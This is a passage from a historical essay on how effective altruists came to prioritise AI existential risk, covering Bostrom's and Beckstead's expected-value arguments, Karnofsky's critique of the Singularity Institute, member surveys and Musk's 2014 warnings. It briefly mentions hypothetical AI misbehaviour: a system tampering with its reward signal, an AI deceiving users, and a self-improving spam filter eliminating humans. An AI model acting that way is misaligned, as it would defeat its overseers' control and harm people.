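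Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, should care far more about safety than speed, even though the value of settling space sooner looks like a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. People today could hasten or delay settlement by a few decades at most, while a catastrophe could prevent it altogether. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 per cent of one billion years is ten million, so reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

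Ten years later he showed that the argument did not need space travel. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quoted Parfit's comparison and assumed only that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years. If a life lasts about a century, the sum is:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Now suppose that somebody cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is:

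10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

So a reduction in extinction risk far too small to measure would be worth as much as saving 100 million people. Under Bostrom's larger estimates of the number of future lives, it would be worth far more.

| Assumed future | Possible lives | Expected lives gained by a cut of 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people at a time on Earth, for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ |
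| Biological humans throughout the reachable universe | about 10³² | about 10²⁴ |
| Human-like minds running on computers | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ |

Bostrom then gave the computer estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right and considered a cut in risk of just 10⁻²⁰. He valued this cut at 10²⁰ lives, although his own inputs multiply to 10³⁰. His figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, but this does not affect his conclusion, because both numbers are far larger than the world's present population.

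Bostrom derived a rule from these sums that he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity impartially, and accepted that there are other moral aims. He stated his assumptions that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it does not matter when people live or whether they exist yet.

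People who reject those assumptions may still want to prevent extinction. Bostrom quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a shared project that deserves our loyalty. Bostrom also suggested that each generation might have a duty to pass on what it inherited. Neither reason can be multiplied by 10¹⁶ future lives, so they make extinction terrible without implying that a tiny reduction in its probability outweighs curing a disease.

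### Beckstead's thesis

The philosopher Nick Beckstead, a member of the movement, developed the argument at book length in his doctoral thesis. Bostrom, Ord and Parfit commented on the thesis, and MacAskill read every chapter. According to *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser 2013), Beckstead had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and had just joined Bostrom's institute.

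In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) tried to show that the conclusion follows from four assumptions that many non-utilitarians could accept. He divided history into long periods, such as centuries, and asked how to value history as a whole.

Beckstead's first assumption was that history's value is roughly the sum of how well each period goes. In his example, world leaders decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that a vast and happy population lived long ago in a distant part of the universe. Beckstead thought it would be absurd for the leaders to decide that the system mattered less because so much good had already happened.

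He also assumed that a period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one, and that it doesn't matter when a period occurs. To illustrate the point about timing, he borrowed Parfit's example of a person who leaves broken glass in a wood. A child who steps on it in 110 years suffers as much as a child who steps on it in ten, but an economist who discounted the future at 5 per cent a year would count the later injury as less than a hundredth as bad. Finally, he assumed that an uncertain prospect is worth exactly its expected value.

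Beckstead then estimated how long humanity might last. He thought it overconfident to put the chance of surviving another billion years below 1 per cent. If humanity did survive that long, he gave it at least a further 1 per cent chance of settling other stars and lasting 100 trillion years, until the last of them burn out. That makes at least 10 billion expected years:

1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years

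Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would therefore add 10,000 expected years, or a hundred centuries. Even if those centuries were no better than ours, this would do a hundred times as much good as making the present century twice as good.

Of this value, 99.9 per cent comes from the chance of a future in space, which Beckstead put at one in 10,000 for this calculation. Without it, a 1 per cent chance of a billion years on Earth gives 10 million expected years, a thousandth of his total. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would add only ten expected years, so doubling the quality of the present century would be the better choice. Beckstead believed that the true chances of survival were higher than 1 per cent, which would help his case.

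Beckstead did not ask for much confidence in his thesis, and wrote that he had little himself. In notes of a later conversation, he called the argument's empirical and decision-theoretic assumptions "admittedly debatable". In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, a plan for the thesis, he said that relaxing them significantly would make other causes, such as health in poor countries, more pressing.

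Beckstead also rejected Bostrom's maxipok in favour of a broader aim, improving the path along which civilisation develops. Preventing extinction is one way to improve the whole future, but he thought a lasting improvement in moral values or political institutions might be another, and could be easier to achieve. Philosophers still debate this, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines whether people who give priority to the long-term future should work only on existential risk.

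In August 2015 EA Global, the movement's main conference, posted a talk by Bostrom titled "Astronomical stakes". By then effective altruists had a detailed argument for putting extinction risk first, whether or not they accepted it. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) presented a more rigorous version and argued that it follows from a much wider range of moral views than Bostrom or Beckstead had used.

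### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

None of this establishes which risk to work on. For that, effective altruists used a method they also applied to poverty and animal welfare. They compared problems by scale (how much good it would do to solve the problem), neglectedness (how little money and labour it already receives) and tractability (how far extra effort would help), which 80,000 Hours calls solvability. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, these are three ratios that multiply to give the good done by each extra dollar:

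(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel. Splitting up the calculation this way is useful because people can sometimes estimate the parts when they can't estimate the whole.

In 2015 people mostly applied the method to AI qualitatively. Open Philanthropy, which then worked closely with GiveWell, used nearly the same three criteria. In an update that March, it called AI "highly important" but could not tell how crowded the field would be after Musk's $10 million gift. It ranked biosecurity first, partly because it saw real ways to improve preparedness and thought the subject suited a full-time specialist. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short investigation from that August, put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future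 of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Open Philanthropy's staff called Bostrom's argument about losing control of a machine "highly speculative", though plausible enough to prepare for.

80,000 Hours first published its framework in April 2016, and by early 2017 it had replaced a rough grade for solvability with a numerical definition. Robert Wiblin then scored AI in a profile for the organisation. In these scores, two extra points on any factor represent a tenfold difference.

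| Factor | Score for AI | Estimate behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | A 1 to 10 per cent chance of a serious catastrophe within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | About $10 million a year in funding |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1 per cent |

By Wiblin's estimate, the world had spent only $3 million on AI safety in 2015, which would have earned about 9 for neglectedness.

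These scores imply an estimate of what one person could achieve. On the organisation's scale, a score of 15 corresponds to removing an extinction risk of about 3 per cent. Wiblin thought that fewer than 100 people were working on the problem. If another hundred joined them and removed 1 per cent of the risk, it would fall by 0.03 percentage points, or about three in a million for each newcomer. Multiplying that by Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives gives 30 billion lives for each new worker.

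80,000 Hours warned that such figures are "extremely approximate" and recommended using the scores only to compare problems. Even comparisons need care, because a narrowly defined problem tends to score better than a broad one. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on an effective altruist forum, argues that the organisation gives too much weight to how few people work on a problem. For AI, the least certain number is the 1 per cent for solvability. Spending is on record, but nobody had ever made a superintelligence safer, so there was no experience from which to estimate what doubling the effort would do.

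By 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, was ready to make AI a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he judged the cause's importance extremely high, its neglectedness high and its tractability "reasonable". He thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely overall, but was willing to act on low probabilities when so much was at stake.

### Pascal's mugging

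Many people distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous prize. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for a wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward. The passer-by thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the promise is true. If the stranger offers a reward worth more than a quadrillion wallets, the passer-by should hand over the wallet to maximize expected value. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Pascal's wager on the existence of God. Bostrom's argument about reducing extinction risk by 10⁻²⁰ looks uncomfortably similar to the stranger's offer.

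Beckstead devoted two chapters to the problem. Simply refusing to gamble on long odds has a drawback. Suppose humanity is certain of a thousand good years and can swap them for a 99 per cent chance of ten thousand. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.99. After a thousand such trades, humanity has about one chance in 23,000 of surviving for an extremely long time, and otherwise gets nothing. Anyone who wants to avoid that outcome has to refuse one of the trades, and so give up ten times as many years for a slightly better chance of getting any.

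Beckstead called people who refuse the trades "timid" and those who keep accepting them "reckless". He argued that recklessness leads to "fanaticism", the view that any chance at all of an infinitely good outcome is better than a certain but finitely good one. He had no solution, and recommended that people go on using their inconsistent principles "tastefully". The premise about expected value therefore lacks a full defence.

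For AI, effective altruists can reply that the probabilities are not tiny. Wiblin put the chance of a serious catastrophe at 1 to 10 per cent, and compared work on it to fire insurance, which people buy without being sure that their house will burn down. Even one worker's share, at three in a million, is hundreds of times greater than the 10⁻⁸ in Bostrom's cautious example. Bostrom used such small numbers to show that his conclusion held even for tiny probabilities, and someone choosing a career in 2015 did not need to rely on them.

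The reply is good on the danger itself but weaker on the chance that a given person or donation will avert it, since the estimate of three in a million depends on the guess about solvability. If the true figure were a million times smaller, a donor would be acting on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, as in the case of Pascal's stranger.

### Whether people who may never exist have a claim on us

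Some philosophers hold that an action can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for somebody. On this person-affecting view, a child who is never conceived loses nothing, because that child never exists. Extinction would then be terrible for the people it killed, but the 10¹⁶ lives that never began would not add to the harm.

In 2003, Bostrom considered how much extinction should matter to somebody with a person-affecting view. Sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this put it "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease, so that such a person should regard extinction as very important but not as overriding everything else. He added that if there were even a 1 per cent chance that people alive now would live long enough to benefit from space colonization, they would have an enormous amount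 to lose from extinction. They would also have a reason to want colonization soon, since they might otherwise die of old age first.

Beckstead argued that the strict person-affecting view has implications that are hard to believe. It implies that a future of people with wonderful lives is no better than a future of different people whose lives are barely worth living, if none of these people exist yet, because nobody would be worse off either way. His argument still holds on a milder view, which counts possible people for less than actual people. If each possible life counted for only a thousandth of an actual one, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives would be equivalent to 10¹³ actual lives, still more than a thousand times the number of people alive.

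On a common intermediate view, we have no moral reason to create happy people but strong reasons not to create miserable ones. Mogensen argues in *What does the future ask of us?* that the long-run future can still be overwhelmingly important on this view, given certain further assumptions. But this supports improving the future more than it supports preventing extinction. If happy lives add nothing and miserable lives count against the total, the distant future gives us no reason to prevent extinction and may even give us a reason to welcome it.

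Effective altruists who took AI risk seriously could have argued for reducing it without counting future people. On Wiblin's figures, doubling the $10 million spent each year would cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly seven billion people then alive, that reduction would save about two million lives in expectation. Each life saved would cost around $5, far less than any health charity can achieve.

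Unless future lives are counted, the argument depends heavily on the estimates. If the risk were a thousandth of what Wiblin supposed, the cost would be $5,000 a life, and work on AI would have no clear advantage over malaria nets. With 10¹⁶ future lives included, the estimates could be wrong by a factor of a million and work on AI would still save more lives per dollar. The astronomical numbers matter most when nobody knows how large the risk is or how to reduce it, as was the case in 2015.

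### Whether anyone can affect the far future

The effects of most things people do now will fade or become untraceable within a few centuries. Beckstead agreed that the distant effects of ordinary actions are very hard to predict, and noted that nobody could have foreseen the consequences of the life of Jesus. Extinction is different because it is permanent, so someone who prevents it does not need to know what people will do with the next billion years. Beckstead also thought it plausible that humanity could lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, because it had probably already done so by tracking large asteroids, reducing its nuclear arsenals and monitoring disease outbreaks.

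David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written at length against the argument, contends in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that its large estimates have been inflated. He begins with cumulative risk, the chance that something destroys humanity at any point over the whole period. To reach Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. Averting a disaster in this century achieves little if another one follows in the next.

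The expected number of future lives is far smaller if the risk of extinction stays high. Bostrom reported that people who study the subject typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent. If the risk of extinction were 20 per cent in every century, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries (1 ÷ 0.2). With a billion people in each, that is five billion future lives. A cut of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk would then be worth 50 lives, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's calculation. Humanity would need an average risk of about one in 14 million per century to have an even chance of lasting a billion years.

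So people who believe the danger is high now must also believe that it will soon fall almost to nothing. Parfit believed this, writing in 2011 that humanity was living through "the hinge of history" and would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely for a few centuries. Beckstead and Bostrom gave a reason: once people live on many planets, no single disaster can kill them all. Bostrom added that an advanced civilisation would have superintelligent advisers to help it foresee dangers, so his case for worrying about AI rests partly on the hope that AI will turn out well. These are reasonable conjectures, but the size of the stakes depends on them, and nobody can check a prediction that the risk will stay near zero for millions of centuries.

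Karnofsky had a more practical doubt about AI. He wrote that he had long considered the cause important and neglected, but that his biggest reservation had been tractability. Advanced AI might be more than a century away, and researchers preparing for it could waste their time on methods that nobody would end up using. He changed his mind for two reasons. He had come to think there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would be developed within 20 years. He had also found technical problems that seemed worth solving whenever it arrived, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its reward signal.

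Karnofsky still thought it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. He believed that efforts to draw attention to the risks had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which could lead governments to regulate too early or in the wrong way.

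## How far the movement had accepted that argument by 2016

Karnofsky had resisted the case for working on AI for years before he made it a priority. In 2007, when he and Elie Hassenfeld were starting GiveWell, he met several people who later became part of the effective altruism movement. As he recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), they introduced him to Yudkowsky's ideas and pointed him to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. When he tried such arguments on friends, the usual reaction was that they "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". In a short blog post (GiveWell 2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor.

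### The case against the Singularity Institute

GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute, and in 2012 Karnofsky answered them at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. The institute wanted to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, meaning a superintelligence whose goals are close enough to what people want. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that it had succeeded, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its argument that the AI was safe. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if somebody switched the AI on.

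The argument might contain a mistake, or the programmers might have defined safety wrongly. They might have given the machine the values they intended without foreseeing where those values would lead. Even with safe goals, the machine might have a faulty picture of the world. By the institute's own reasoning, a small error in any of these could be fatal. Karnofsky thought complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them along the way, and this plan allowed no testing.

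Karnofsky thought there was a safer design, which he explained using Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, ask for another or ignore it. He called software like this a tool. An agent also calculates which action would best achieve some aim, but then carries it out. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can leave out the second. Karnofsky argued that a tool would not want anything and would therefore have no reason to deceive its users, who could ask it for help in designing a safe agent. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on the idea and assumed that any advanced AI would be an agent.

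Some supporters had told Karnofsky that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anybody that reckless would also ignore the institute's theory, since using it would slow them down. He thought security measures to stop them would be more useful.

His remaining objection was that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. Specialised programs already outdid people at many tasks, and the list was growing. Before a general superintelligence arrived, they might change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He concluded that its work would most likely have no effect, and that if it had any, it would increase the risk of extinction by encouraging people to build agents.

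Karnofsky was also unimpressed by the institute as an organisation. Its staff published little and spent much of their time on blog posts and on training people to reason better. The institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. It also lacked impressive endorsements. Supporters had named Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as endorsers, but after watching both speak at the institute's conferences, Karnofsky suspected that they disagreed with its main argument. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which would be odd if he expected advanced AI to be catastrophic by default.

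In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, one of effective altruism's most influential figures, advised people not to give to the Singularity Institute, the main charity working on AI risk. Many of its supporters told him that its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that the institute's most prominent people rejected it too. But he called reducing extinction risks a relatively promising cause for philanthropy, and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund until better organisations appeared.

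The replies were friendly. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Yudkowsky responded to the tool proposal. He argued that people can judge a driving route because they know what they want from one and can understand the whole plan, but a superintelligence's plan for curing a disease might be far too complicated for anyone to check. The machine would have to choose which side effects to mention, and it could choose well only if it already understood what people care about, which was the problem the institute was trying to solve. His reply shows that a tool could be dangerous without wanting to deceive anyone, but not that an agent would be just as safe.

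### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed that the risk of building a machine with the wrong goals was real. His original doubts had come mainly from the silence of experts and had little to do with tool AI. He had assumed that every important subject has a community of qualified people, and that if computer scientists ignored the institute, they probably had strong arguments against it that they had not bothered to write down. The difference between tools and agents was his best guess at those arguments.

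Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. He skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it was published and thought it made much the same case as Yudkowsky's institute, only more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but it received "a great deal of positive attention, including from public figures". Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the experts had no hidden counterarguments. He concluded that no academic field was responsible for the question, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and the staff of Yudkowsky's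 institute.

He also noticed that none of the researchers who criticised the book used his argument about tools. That is weak evidence against the argument, since he had just found that few of them had thought about the subject. Progress in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, gave him a better reason to doubt the argument, because the technique seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools. He had also expected a tool to show its reasoning openly, but deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, produced systems whose reasoning people could not easily inspect.

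Karnofsky's account suggests that the public warnings influenced the movement, in addition to any influence it had on them. Public figures' praise for Bostrom's book helped persuade Karnofsky, who headed what became one of the largest funders of AI safety. He had asked for better endorsements in 2012, and the cause had received them by 2015.

He also gave effective altruists much of the credit for the attention AI risk had received, but he was using the name broadly. In Open Philanthropy's document he called the people who first told him about AI "pre-effective-altruists", because the term "effective altruism" did not exist in 2007 and altruism was not clearly their main interest. He associated them with *Overcoming Bias* and LessWrong, where people mostly discussed rationality. Much of what he credited to effective altruism therefore began in the rationalist community, which became more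 interested in charity from about 2010, when LessWrong held a contest for the best article on efficient giving.

### A 10 per cent chance within 20 years

Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI a major priority in 2016 depended partly on a forecast about "transformative AI". In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined this as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify by doing most of the world's full-time jobs, as they existed in 2016, at about the cost of human labour, or by doing the scientific work behind some other world-changing technology. It would not need to match people at everything, so transformative AI might arrive well before a superintelligence.

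Karnofsky was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support his estimate of at least a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent. The best available survey of AI researchers also supported his estimate. Respondents gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). But he gave the survey little weight because he believed most respondents had answered without much thought.

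Karnofsky relied more on recent progress. In a standard test of image recognition, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1 per cent. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Deep learning contributed to both results, which suggested that a few general methods might work across many kinds of task. He thought that one to three more breakthroughs of similar importance might be enough.

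To test this, a small group of researchers listed the kinds of human reasoning that machines could not do. It was not clear that the list was very long, or that anything on it required decades of trial and error. Together, the group's estimates supported at least a 10 per cent chance. Karnofsky did not consider this Pascal's mugging, because his investigation could have produced a lower number. By comparison, he gave no more than a 5 per cent chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

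His choice of advisers was the weak point. He relied most on Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later helped found the AI company Anthropic, and on Jacob Steinhardt. All three were junior researchers and close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. Most of their discussions were private, so outsiders could not check the reasoning.

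Open Philanthropy listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among its reservations and looked for critics. It requested 35 conversations with AI researchers it did not already know well and had 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. The researchers it spoke to were generally supportive, but most had spent little time on the question. This makes their support less reassuring, since Karnofsky had complained that survey respondents answered without much thought.

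### What members told the surveys

One foundation's priorities do not show what ordinary effective altruists believed. In May 2014, two groups within the movement, .impact and Charity Science, released a survey of its members. Of the 1,146 people who answered the question about membership, 813 considered themselves effective altruists. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours thought at the time that there were only one or two thousand in the world. Respondents could say they supported any number of causes.

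| Cause | Supporters in 2014 | Share of the 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 579 | 71% |
| Charities that promote or evaluate other charities | 422 | 52% |
| Improving people's rationality | 411 | 51% |
| AI risk | 332 | 41% |
| Other existential risks | 301 | 37% |
| Animal welfare | 296 | 36% |
| Other concerns about the far future | 233 | 29% |

In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues counted 441 people, or 54 per cent, who supported at least one of AI risk, other existential risks and the far future. They described poverty as the clear leader. A commenter on the forum version disagreed, saying the movement's main causes were "roughly evenly split" because the largest had less than twice the support of the smallest.

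Both readings depend on who answered the survey. The organisers had no list of effective altruists to sample from, so they advertised the survey where they expected to find them. They shared it on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. More respondents came from LessWrong than from any other source, and 31 per cent of the effective altruists in the sample had first heard of the movement there. Respondents who came from LessWrong were more likely to support work on existential risk. The survey therefore probably overstated support for work on AI, but poverty still had the most support of any cause.

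Under the astronomical-stakes argument, reducing existential risk should be the top priority, which is a much more demanding standard than supporting it as a cause. The next survey, released in November 2015, asked about top priorities and found 2,352 people who considered themselves effective altruists. According to .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, 37 per cent of them named poverty as the top priority. Research into which causes to prioritise came second, with 9.4 per cent. AI and animal welfare must therefore each have had 9.4 per cent or less, although the options related to extinction combined could have exceeded that.

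This sample was not random either, but the organisers first posted the survey only in the movement's Facebook group and asked members not to share it. They then compared these respondents with later ones from elsewhere and found no statistically significant difference in the causes the two groups put first. This evidence suggests that by the end of 2015 many effective altruists accepted that AI risk deserved some of the movement's effort, but few thought it should come before everything else.

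Opinion was moving towards AI, though. In *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time*, Hurford and Barnett (2017) matched 184 people who had answered the survey in both 2015 and 2017. Almost 20 per cent had raised AI to a top or near-top priority in the meantime, and about 4 per cent had moved it out of that group. Poverty had a net loss of eight people. All 184 had stayed interested enough to answer twice, so the results don't cover people who lost interest. They suggest that members often came to care about AI after joining, which would mean the movement was less focused on AI in 2014 and early 2015 than it later became.

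### Where the money went

The gap between global poverty and AI risk was wider in donations than in opinion. In the 2014 survey, 211 effective altruists reported giving to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). The institute still came fourth among all charities, behind the three that GiveWell recommended.

Respondents to the 2015 survey reported giving about $6.8 million to charity in 2014. A reader commenting on the results estimated that this was about 20 per cent of the donations GiveWell attributed to its research that year, which implies that GiveWell's total was around $30 million. Excluding grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, leaves perhaps $13 million. These figures are rough, and many of GiveWell's donors may never have heard of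 effective altruism.

Spending on AI safety was far smaller. Wiblin's figure for worldwide spending in 2015, $3 million, was about a tenth of what GiveWell had directed to its charities a year earlier. It was also less than a third of Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute, which therefore exceeded what effective altruists had raised for AI safety in a year.

Open Philanthropy helped fund the grants that the Future of Life Institute made with Musk's money. Even when it called AI its biggest bet in 2016, it was referring mainly to its senior staff's time. It saw few organisations ready to receive large grants and was unsure whether it would find any that year.

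### Poverty in the books, AI at the conference

Two books introduced the movement to a wide readership in 2015, and neither presented AI as the top priority. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* explains effective altruism mostly through health and poverty programmes, and covers global catastrophes near the end as one of several problems readers might work on. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writing on famine inspired many of the movement's founders, left human extinction to the last chapter of *The Most Good You Can Do*. He took the argument about future generations seriously there and included a hostile superintelligence among the possible dangers, but most of the people he describes in the book gave to the poor or worked to help animals.

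The journalist Dylan Matthews got a very different impression that August from EA Global, held at Google's headquarters in California with Musk among the speakers. Matthews was sympathetic to the movement and had expected to hear about global poverty, but he reported in Vox that existential risk, and AI in particular, had dominated the event. He found it suspicious that a movement full of programmers had decided that the best way to help the world was to pay for computer science research.

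Matthews also attacked the calculation behind it, on grounds close to Pascal's mugging. He argued that nobody knew whether a donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would cut the risk of extinction by a tiny amount or a vastly smaller one. Scott Alexander replied on his blog that Matthews had simply added zeroes to the probability. Alexander argued that saying a donation has so little chance of helping is itself an extremely confident claim, and that nobody knew enough about AI to make it.

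In 2012 Karnofsky had made much the same complaint as Matthews. By 2016 he had spent more time with staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, and found that they seldom relied on tiny probabilities. They usually expected to be able to argue that the events they feared had a probability of at least 1 per cent, or even 10 per cent. Like Wiblin's estimates, these figures don't establish whether a particular donation would help.

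The article and the surveys are compatible, because people who travel to speak at a conference are usually more committed than those who fill in an online form. The conference also took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, where AI companies and the rationalist community were both strong. Later surveys found a similar division between more and less engaged members. In *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, 47 per cent of highly engaged members gave top priority only to a cause concerned with the long-term future, and 13 per cent only to a cause concerned with the present. Among less engaged members, causes concerned with the present were slightly ahead, by 31 per cent to 26.

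AI has since caught up with global poverty as a priority in the movement as a whole. *EA Survey 2019 Series* reported that global poverty was still the most popular single cause in 2019, followed by climate change and then AI. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize* found that about 70 per cent of respondents to the 2024 survey rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, and about the same share gave global health and poverty that rating. Slightly more respondents chose AI than global health and poverty as their single top cause.

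## Elon Musk: what he said in 2014 and 2015, and where the worry came from

By the time Musk spoke at EA Global in August 2015, he had been publicly warning about AI for fourteen months. In the first five months, he went from mentioning a film to predicting serious danger within five to ten years. The changes in his wording give some clues to what he had been reading and whom he had been talking to.

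### From *The Terminator* to "summoning the demon"

In June 2014 the American business channel CNBC put SpaceX at the top of its list of disruptive companies and interviewed Musk. He seldom invested in companies he did not run, so an interviewer asked why he had put money into Vicarious, a start-up trying to copy the workings of the brain in software. Musk replied that he had also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. He said he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" because he thought AI could have a dangerous outcome, and that he was not looking for a return.

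When the interviewers asked what danger he meant, he mentioned *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity. They asked what anyone could do about it, and he said, "I don't know." He pointed out that the AI's creators in the film had not expected it to turn on them. Fortune (2017) later quoted him as saying that "there are some scary outcomes" and that people should try to make sure the outcomes are good. When an interviewer suggested escaping to Mars, he answered that the AI "will chase us there pretty quickly".

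*Superintelligence* came out the following month, so Musk could not have got any of this from the published book. He might have seen a draft, since an early manuscript was circulating in 2011, but anyone who had seen the film could have said what he said on CNBC.

On 3 August he recommended the book on Twitter and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second message, which Pasick (2014) reproduced in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but called that outcome "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

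According to ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), Musk made the comparison after reading *Superintelligence*, which was not due out in the United States until 1 September, so he must have had a British or early copy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* adds that he also recommended *Our Final Invention* (2013), in which the documentary maker James Barrat makes a similar case for general readers. Barrat had interviewed Yudkowsky and Omohundro for it, so both books Musk recommended are connected to people who were working on the problem before effective altruism existed. It would help to know who recommended the books to him, but reporters focused on the comparison with nuclear weapons.

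His reading showed in early October, at a *Vanity Fair* conference in San Francisco. Geier (2014) reported in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* that Musk told the writer Walter Isaacson he feared a machine capable of "recursive self-improvement" whose "utility function" was bad for humanity. The first phrase describes the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. A utility function scores every possible outcome, so that the machine can choose the action that leads to the highest score. Musk's example was a program for deleting spam. If it could keep improving itself, it might decide that the best way to get rid of spam was to get rid of humans, who are the source of it.

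Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, the spam filter has a dull goal and no malice. Both technical phrases were common on LessWrong and among researchers like Bostrom, and Musk had not used either on CNBC. By October, then, he had absorbed the argument at least in outline. Science fiction influenced him too. In the same conversation he admitted that he might spend too much time reading it, and he said again that Mars would be no refuge.

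Musk gave his best-known warning on 24 October at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in answer to an audience question, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," he said, comparing AI developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. He thought HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" beside what was possible, The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported. The same article quotes the investor Roger McNamee, who had told CNBC that people might well pollute the earth beyond repair long before anyone got such AI to work.

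Musk also told the MIT audience that he was "increasingly inclined" to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. He probably did not get this idea from Bostrom's book, which is mainly about the machines themselves. Karnofsky was wary of early regulation.

By then Musk had a formal tie to researchers in the field. A few days after the MIT talk, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) mentioned on its website that he had joined its advisory board "several months ago". He could have joined before or after the CNBC interview, so it is unclear whether he joined because he was worried or became more worried after joining.

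### The comment he had not meant to publish

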